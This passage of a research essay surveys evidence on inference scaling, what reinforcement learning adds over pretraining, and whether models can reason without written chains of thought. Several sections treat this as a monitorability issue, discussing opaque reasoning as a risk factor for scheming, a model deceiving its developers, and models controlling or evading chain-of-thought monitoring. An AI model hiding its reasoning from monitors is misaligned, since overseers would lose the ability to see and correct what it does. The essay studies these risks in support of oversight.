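| Calendar planning | 27.9% | 86.1% | 58.2 |
| Olympiad-level mathematics | 26.9% | 67.5% | 40.6 |
| Shortest route through a set of points | 10.2% | 45.8% | 35.6 |
| Questions about a maze | 45.1% | 80.0% | 34.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.1% | 76.7% | 28.6 |
| Positions of objects on a map | 66.4% | 83.8% | 17.4 |

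Calendar planning, which means finding a meeting time that fits everyone's constraints, gained more than olympiad mathematics. Still, most of these tasks have exact answers and require tracking many conditions, so they resemble the symbolic problems on which chain of thought always worked. The last column also includes the effect of o1's training.

Longer reasoning did not reliably produce better answers. DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2025 but scored within three points of it. When a single model wrote more than usual, it could be a sign that the model was having difficulty with the problem. All the reasoning models did worse on the chemistry and biology questions in GPQA, even though they used more tokens on them.

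Ho and Berg looked at a wider set of benchmarks. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of them, but raised scores by more than five points on most of the rest. It helped little with writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most on tasks where a program can check the answer, because those tasks are easier to train on. One exception is a test of open-ended creative answers, where o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a conventional model known for its writing and probably trained on more compute.

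In a newer study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with much larger token budgets than usual. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the token budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
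|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

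TerminalBench had the second-largest gain per tenfold increase in token budget. Its raw gain was almost as small as HealthBench's, but its budget grew by only about a third. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large produced almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

These budgets count everything the model reads and writes, including code and the output of tools. All the runs had reasoning on, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call to the model. The extra budget therefore mostly allowed more rounds of work.

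Models could also submit up to 999 answers, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Some of the improvement comes from repeated attempts, which are of limited use to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

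McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally made better use of large budgets. As the budget grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the later ones mostly kept improving. This is the same kind of joint effect as in the invented table, but these newer models may differ in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning.

### Longer reasoning or longer tasks?

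Token use also rises because models now take on bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that people often confuse this with longer reasoning on the same task. A model will use more tokens on a ten-hour programming task than on a one-hour task, just as a human programmer would need more time. Redwood would call the increase inference scaling only if the model's cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same job.

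Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. It thinks the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably an exception, where models made productive use of much more computation relative to human cost. Its charts illustrate this distinction with invented data, so they don't test it.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the fewest tokens any model needed for each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would take. It reports that tokens grow as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs at most about twice as many tokens. That would support Redwood's view. But AISI also gives rough examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, which suggest much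 faster growth. The full analysis hasn't been published yet, and I wouldn't rely on the exponent until it is.

Models seem much more capable with a larger token budget. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models have an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take humans about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on tasks that take humans about 14 hours.

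Redwood Research notes that a software project requires at least as many tokens as a concise version of the finished code, whereas a model could in principle answer a mathematics problem with a single token. Models with stronger forward passes could therefore omit most of the text they now write for mathematics, but they would still have to write the code for software. A monitor could read that code to see what the model did, but might learn little about why.

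### Does the need for long reasoning last?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argued that future gains would depend even more on longer reasoning, because reinforcement learning was becoming too expensive to scale up. His main evidence was a pair of graphs from OpenAI's o1 announcement, in which 100 times more reasoning per question raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

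Both graphs have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and Ord read the slope for reinforcement learning as almost exactly half the slope for thinking. The same gain would then take twice as many tenfold increases, so reinforcement learning would have to grow 10,000-fold to match 100 times more thinking. (The rounded scores give a smaller factor of about 4,300, based on a 60-point gain at 33 points per hundredfold increase.) A later OpenAI graph of o1 and o3 showed scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, which is close to his rule.

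The two graphs may not fully separate the effects of training and response length. If o1's responses grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, the reinforcement learning graph includes some of the benefit of longer reasoning, and training by itself would contribute even less than Ord estimates.

Scaling up reinforcement learning had added little to total training compute because it started at a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point, and that longer reasoning would soon be the main way left to turn more compute into better results.

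Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this, including that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs productively, and that it doesn't seem to fit more steps into individual forward passes. If that is right, reinforcement learning has improved what models can do when they reason in text, but has added little to what they can do without writing out their reasoning.

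It treats the 10,000-fold figure as less certain. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord estimated the slopes from only a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one, although at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

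Epoch AI also objects that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting needed about 5 million, and the total price was about a third as high. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score fell rapidly, but noted that much of the progress at the top had required more expensive models.

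Some of this fall comes from cheaper chips and smaller models, which don't affect how much reasoning a monitor can read. But in the FrontierMath example, the newer model also wrote almost 90% fewer tokens for a similar score. Models may have learned to reason more concisely, as Claude did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Epoch AI also mentions evidence that models can do more in a single forward pass than before, which would let them handle some tasks with much less text. So the hardest tasks at any given time may need very long reasoning, but the text needed for a fixed task keeps shrinking, and a dangerous task that now takes pages of reasoning could later take a few lines.

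### Reporting curves instead of scores

Developers and testers usually publish one score per model, which causes much of the confusion about where progress comes from. In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that evaluators should instead plot performance against the computation a model uses. He also wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks, their rules for managing dangerous capabilities, to account for people who use far more computation than a typical test does.

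The invented table shows why one number is not enough. Training appears to have improved the model by 10 points if the tester allows only short reasoning, and by 45 points if the tester allows long reasoning. The improvement is 60 points if the old model gets a short limit and the new one gets a long limit.

METR (2026), which tests what AI models can do, makes a similar point in a July note on measuring ability. A score at a fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes if performance reliably levels off early. It is less useful when performance keeps rising at high spending, as it did for all six models on TerminalBench and all ten that AISI tested on short cybersecurity tasks.

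Curves for successive models would show whether newer ones improve mainly at short reasoning lengths or long ones. That would fill the gap between generations that Ord couldn't. The curves would also need a point where the model writes no reasoning, which the usual "thinking off" setting doesn't provide.

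## Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw out what pretraining supplied?

A model trained with reinforcement learning often gains much more from long reasoning than its base model does. The training may have taught it to solve new kinds of problems, or it may have made it more likely to produce solutions the base model could already write in, say, one of a hundred attempts. In the second case, long reasoning uses what pretraining supplied and can't replace further pretraining for long. Researchers test this by giving the base model many more attempts to see whether it can solve the same problems.

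### Counting attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt, while a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
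|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

In this invented case, the trained model is 30 times better with one attempt, but the base model solves more problems with 46 or more. Training made some solutions reliable and eliminated the others.

In practice nobody knows p. Testers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

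$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only wrong answers. With 10 attempts and 2 correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five are all wrong, so pass@5 is 78%. Testers then average these pass@k values over the problems. Putting p = 0.2 into the first formula instead gives 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

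### The crossing curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found the same crossing in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) to versions trained with RLVR. The six tests ranged from GSM8K's school problems to the 2024 AIME. Both versions received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

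With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning, although the starting models there had already had some instruction training.

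Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps added about 3 points of improvement and lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points.

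On the 2024 AIME, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RLVR-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes existing reasoning paths more likely and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

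### Lucky guesses

A model with hundreds of attempts may reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times on each problem would get about 64% of them right. Guessing probably helps base models more than models trained with reinforcement learning, because base models give more varied answers. The chance of a lucky guess is a serious objection to any AIME score that allows so many attempts.

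To check whether the models had guessed their correct answers, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then had a valid solution to 5 of 6 hard problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model to 4 of 6. These samples are small. The programming results are better evidence, because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a guess.

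The validity of a solution is also a matter of degree. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct concerns a town where 900 residents own various items. The model chose the right method but wrote 1,924 for a sum that is 2,024, then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancelled, so it reached the right answer partly by luck.

### Longer and broader training

The best-known contrary result is ProRL, a 2025 paper that claims prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. Researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. They argued that this training adds little where the starting model is already well practised, as in mathematics, and much more elsewhere.

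In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the released models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. Several members of the team had also written ProRL. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance would produce some gains and some losses, but not more than three times as many losses as gains.

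Whether ProRL kept its lead over the starting model with more attempts depended on the task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL got 96% right with one attempt and the starting model got 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tried. On a puzzle about counting legs, it led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024.

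So ProRL's claim holds for some tasks, mostly of the kind the paper identified, but not for the test set as a whole. The mathematics totals are less informative because they allow 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per problem, enough for random guessing to solve nearly every AIME problem. The starting model had also already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek R1's outputs, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning adds after that training, rather than what it adds to an ordinary base model.

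ProRL's progress stopped after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted it by sampling 512 responses per problem, up from 16. Training raises the probability of correct responses in the sample, but correct responses outside it can lose probability, and a larger sample misses fewer of them. *BroRL* argues that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from design choices such as sample size. Its evidence is a rise in benchmark scores, which could come from sharpening as well as from new ability.

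In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain how pass@256 can fall while a model learns something new. Their training run drew 8 responses per problem. If one is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model writes. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

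During the same training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total fell. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes among the 8 responses, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The model would have learned nothing from these problems under DeepSeek's method. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the others, so the model learned to avoid its usual mistakes. The model had no correct solution to copy, which suggests that the new successes came from solutions it could already write but almost never did.

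The full method only matched the base model's pass@256 on one test and beat it by at most 0.4 points on two others. On AIME 2025 it gained 10 points, solving 19 problems instead of 16. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset, these results are good evidence that RLVR need not shrink the range of problems a model can solve, but weak evidence that it expands that range much.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger expansion, achieved with outside help. The method uses 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of a model's ability, trains the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and then applies reinforcement learning. After three such cycles, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Sixty worked solutions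 are very few, but they supply reasoning the model did not produce itself, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) separates three effects that a single reward for correct answers mixes: keeping rare correct solutions, producing common ones more reliably, and discovering new ones. Ordinary RLVR is good at making common solutions more reliable. The experiments since ProRL show that better methods can largely prevent the loss of rare correct solutions. Evidence that models discover new solutions without a teacher is still limited to particular puzzles and a handful of competition problems, in models far smaller than those at the frontier.

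### How reliable steps become new abilities

The line between sharpening and discovery is less clear for long chains. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of getting a whole chain right falls exponentially with its length. If a solution needs 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

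or about once in 38,000 attempts. Raise each step to 99% and the chain succeeds 37% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but a tester who gave the base model 256 attempts would almost certainly record a new ability. (Real models can also notice and fix mistakes, so the decline need not be this steep.)

Studies of the networks' internals also find that training mostly strengthens what the base model already had. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, which are recurring patterns of internal activity that researchers can tie to a meaning. Most of the features that training strengthened already existed in the base model, but 13 had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how networks represent their own arithmetic errors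 and concluded that training changes which outputs the model favours but leaves those representations largely unchanged. The two results are compatible because a network can develop a few features linked to reasoning without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

### A thousand examples

If pretraining supplies most of the ability, a small amount of further training should be enough to bring it out. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *s1* without reinforcement learning. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that smaller models could answer, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring ones with long reasoning. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to reproduce Gemini's text. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

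| Test | Before | After 1,000 examples | With forced thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

For the last column, the researchers stopped the model from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. This helped it solve two more problems on the AIME. The gains levelled off after about six repetitions, and too many could send the model into loops.

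Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions used to train s1 had correct answers, according to an automatic grader. Training on the full set of 59,000 examples from which they were chosen did little better. So the model seems to have learned how to work through problems more than it learned mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents s1 as part of its own work, concludes from this result that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights.

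That is a reasonable reading of the jump from 27% to 50%, but it doesn't cover everything reasoning training does. A Qwen model of the same size trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME, and R1 scored 79.8%. Models trained on random sets of 1,000 examples also did much worse than the one trained on the chosen set, so the content of the examples mattered. Independent researcher Guojun Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the smooth rise of accuracy with thinking time in models like s1 comes largely from cutting their reasoning short. Allowing more tokens mostly restores what the cut removed. Models trained with reinforcement learning learn to write more and exceed their earlier best performance. A few examples can get a model to reason at length, but using ever greater length well seems to take more training.

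### How much a reward can teach

Toby Ord has a more general reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can put much new knowledge into a model. In pretraining, every token of text corrects the network's prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model may write tens of thousands of tokens to earn one verdict, right or wrong. If its chance of success is p, that verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

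bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.14 bits when p is 2%, and nothing when the model always fails. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of this training than per hour of pretraining.

Ord connects this with the poor returns he found in OpenAI's graphs. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. By published estimates, the same gain would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. By Ord's reading, reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as longer reasoning does, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to get that gain.

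Chen and colleagues trained a model on about 7,500 problems, with 8 responses to each and 20 passes, for a total of 1.2 million verdicts. At one bit each, that is 150 kilobytes of information. Standard methods still raised the model's pass@1 on MATH500 from 64.5% to as much as 77.5%, though Chen and colleagues note that part of the improvement was better formatting of answers. 150 kilobytes seems too little to convey a large body of mathematics, but it could easily be enough to select among methods the model already knew. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, sees the small size of such updates as a reason for hope about the content of models' reasoning.

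Low information per attempt does not by itself explain Ord's slopes. If reinforcement learning were 10,000 times less efficient throughout training, its curve on a logarithmic axis would move to the right but keep the same slope. The slope becomes shallower only if efficiency keeps falling as training continues. That could happen if responses keep getting longer, as R1-Zero's did, while each is still graded only once.

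Bits also differ in value. Much of what a network learns from an ordinary sentence concerns the author's choice of words, while a verdict concerns whether the model's own reasoning worked. A system can also learn a great deal from a slow source of information. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and surpassed the best human players with winning as its only reward. Yue and colleagues think language models differ because the number of possible responses is so vast that a model can only explore responses close to those pretraining made likely. If so, the main obstacle is exploration, which better methods or far more attempts could improve.

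### Strong passes and long chains

In all these comparisons, the base model could write out its reasoning. Yue and colleagues' base model solved 23 AIME problems using chains of thought, not single forward passes. So even if reinforcement learning adds nothing and the base model could already reach every solution, that doesn't show it could do so in a single pass, because pretraining can supply an ability that a model can use only by writing.

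Most of this evidence is therefore compatible with the view that capability has moved from the single forward pass into generated text. If training mainly selects among written solutions, there is little reason to expect training to make single passes much stronger, and the gains since 2024 are largely in what models do with text.

But every token in a chain comes from a forward pass. In the 100-step example, raising each step's accuracy from 90% to 99% turns a chain that almost always fails into a usable one, and larger pretraining runs are one way to achieve that. This fits the finding of Snell, Lee and colleagues that extra computation helped little on problems a model hardly ever solved. If the base model limits what reinforcement learning can draw out, developers who want longer useful chains will eventually need stronger base models. Those models would probably also work out more without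 writing out their steps.

Even with better forward passes, a model still needs the chain of thought for calculations that are too long for a single pass. It can finish them by writing down each intermediate result, as in the ball-and-cups example.

Pass@k also understates how much reliability matters for safety. A tester with an answer key can draw 256 responses and count the one that worked, but a model trying to deceive its developers has no answer key and may get only one attempt. Training that raises its success rate from one in fifty to one in two would make the model far more dangerous but would barely change pass@256, which is already about 99% at the lower rate.

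## Are models getting better at answering without written reasoning?

Researchers can test whether stronger base models can also do more without written reasoning by giving successive models the same problems, forbidding any written working, and seeing whether scores rise. But these scores can change for reasons unrelated to what a forward pass can do.

### Measuring no-CoT capability

Testers usually turn off the model's reasoning mode, show it a few questions, each followed by only its answer, and ask for the next answer in the same form. If the software allows it, they also start the reply themselves, with text such as "Answer:", so that the model's next token has to be part of the answer. They discard any response that contains more than the answer.

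Without that last step, the model can reason inside the answer, as Qwen3 did with its thinking mode off. Even a bare number can take more than one forward pass. If the model writes 4,719 in two tokens, the second pass can read the first token, so strictly speaking, only the first token of an answer comes from a single pass.

Memorised answers also inflate the score. Testers can avoid this by writing new problems or changing the numbers in old ones, though a familiar type of problem may still be easier than its length suggests.

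A prompt can also make a model look worse than it is. Reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model to write before it answers, so answering instantly is unfamiliar to it. A newer model could then score below an older one even if its forward passes were stronger. The problem is worse for GPT-6 Astra because outside testers can't turn off its reasoning. They can only ask it not to reason and then check whether it complied.

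Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that some recent models do better on math when the prompt repeats the problem several times. The repeats add no information, so they probably work like the filler that helped DeepSeek V3. Stating the problem only once in a test may therefore underestimate what the model can do in real work, where prompts are often thousands of tokens long.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Greenblatt turned scores of this kind into a trend. He considers opaque reasoning ability a key risk factor for scheming and uses immediate answers to easy mathematics problems as a proxy for it. The method comes from METR's work on how long a task AI models can complete. It takes the time t that a person needs for each problem and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

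$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The time horizon h is the length of problem that the model solves half the time, and β determines how fast the success rate falls as problems get longer. If h is 3.5 minutes and β is 1, the model solves a third of the problems that take a person seven minutes.

Greenblatt estimated a no-CoT horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and found that the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. At that rate it would reach an hour around the end of 2028.

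He had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical AIME contestant would take on each problem, rather than timing people. If those estimates are all too high by the same factor, the 3.5-minute figure is wrong but the doubling time is still right. Minutes are also a poor measure of the number of dependent steps, because a person may spend most of three minutes on arithmetic that a network does in a few layers.

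The time horizon in METR's original series, which covered mostly software tasks and didn't limit how much models could write, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster towards the end. The tasks in the two series are too different for a close comparison, but the trends suggest that models' ability without written reasoning has grown quickly, though not as fast as their ability with it.

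### Chaining facts

Mathematics problems mix recall, arithmetic and recognition of familiar patterns, so a higher score could come from improvement in any of these. Questions that join two known facts are easier to interpret. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Stevie Wonder the bridge. A model can write the bridge down in a chain of thought, but without one it has to find the bridge in its lower layers and use it in higher ones.

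In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps inside Llama 2 models. They tested whether mentioning the song strengthened the model's internal signal for Stevie Wonder, and whether boosting that signal made the final answer more consistent with what the model knew about his mother. For some kinds of fact, they found signs of both steps in more than 80% of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

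A right answer to such a question does not prove that the model took both steps. If a song title and the name of the singer's mother often appear together in the training text, the model can link them directly. In a second 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues removed questions where the first and last items were likely to have appeared together. Among the remaining questions where a model knew both separate facts, they counted how often it answered correctly without written reasoning. The best models answered about 80% correctly when the bridge between the facts was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

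In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people, such as who was married to whom and where each person was born. Because the facts were invented, no training document could have contained the answer that came from combining two of them. The models learned each fact but could not combine two invented facts without a chain of thought. When one fact was invented and the other was real, they sometimes could, which is strong evidence that models can do two-hop reasoning internally.

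The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret. Real facts appear many times in pretraining data, in many wordings, so models may store them in a more usable form than facts learned in brief extra training. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial setups can cause spurious failures and that memorisation can cause spurious successes.

Depth explains some of the failures on real facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that networks usually identify the bridge in early layers and look up the second fact later. If the bridge appears too late, the layers that would have retrieved the second fact have already run. The researchers took internal values from a later layer and inserted them at an earlier one, which gave the network another chance to use them. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such transfer produced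 the right answer. (They tried many transfers per question, so this is an upper limit on what a second chance could fix.)

Newer models do much better. Greenblatt built a set of questions from facts that models already know, choosing combinations that were unlikely to appear in training text. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. These are some of the results he published in January 2026:

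| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler text (the numbers from 1 to 300). Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. No model did much better than chance on questions involving four facts. Opus 4 beat the newer Opus 4.5, so the ability does not improve with every release.

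The rise from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro is strong evidence that forward passes have kept improving. Some of it may come from models recalling more of the individual facts or recalling them more reliably. A model that recalls each of two facts correctly 50% of the time gets both right 25% of the time, while one that recalls each correctly 80% of the time gets both right 64% of the time. But better recall is also an improvement in the forward pass, and it lets the model skip text it once had to write.

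Related research looks at what a model has computed before it starts to write. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) cites several studies in which a model's early internal states predicted later reasoning steps. It suggests that on simple tasks, which a model could do in one step, those states may already contain a coarse version of the result. A model may therefore write out reasoning it didn't need, so the length of a chain of thought is a poor measure of how much the model depends on it.

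### OpenAI's study of its own models

OpenAI can test this more directly than outsiders because it has the base model, the trained model and the details of how it made each one. On 10 November 2026, it published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, and 14 colleagues. The study examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which is how far a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the study covers OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

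The two quantities are proxies for monitorability. A model with high no-CoT capability can leave more of its reasoning out of the text, and one with high CoT controllability can make the text less informative. The main findings are:

| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Lower base-model perplexity (better prediction of text) | Better no-CoT reasoning |
| Some changes of architecture | Better no-CoT reasoning |
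| Reinforcement learning | Can increase CoT controllability |
| Model-generated training data | Can increase CoT controllability |

As OpenAI's base models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing, which contradicts the claim that forward-pass ability has stalled. Developers can raise this ability by changing the network's design as well as by training it better. OpenAI has already made one such change, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes as letting models think longer before each token of the chain of thought.

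The headline findings link reinforcement learning to controllability but not to no-CoT reasoning. That fits Epoch AI's view that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more steps into each forward pass. It would also mean the gains in no-CoT capability come mostly from pretraining and architecture, though reinforcement learning may make a smaller contribution that a summary of main effects would leave out.

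The finding on controllability is more surprising, because OpenAI and university researchers had found nearly the opposite in a study published in March 2026. They told models to reason under a constraint, such as avoiding a particular word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most below 10%. Larger open-weight models did better, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cut controllability more than tenfold.

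The two studies may both be right, since Pachocki and colleagues found only that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't train a model to follow instructions about its chain of thought, but rewarding it for following instructions in general might. Training on model-generated text could have a similar effect if the text includes examples of reasoning that follows such instructions. These explanations are guesses, but they imply that the effect on controllability depends on what developers reward and what data they use.

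Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning, and a model that can avoid a forbidden word on request may not be able to disguise a plan while carrying it out. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitoring. The proxies could also miss a problem, because a model that fails to change its reasoning when told to might still leave out something important unprompted.

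Even so, Pachocki and colleagues conclude from the two proxies together that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This conclusion is somewhat more credible because it is inconvenient for OpenAI, which has relied on chain-of-thought monitoring in its own safety arguments. But outsiders can't easily repeat the tests, which used OpenAI's private models.

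### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester runs the model over a passage it has not trained on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and the perplexity is $e^{\mathcal{L}}$. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

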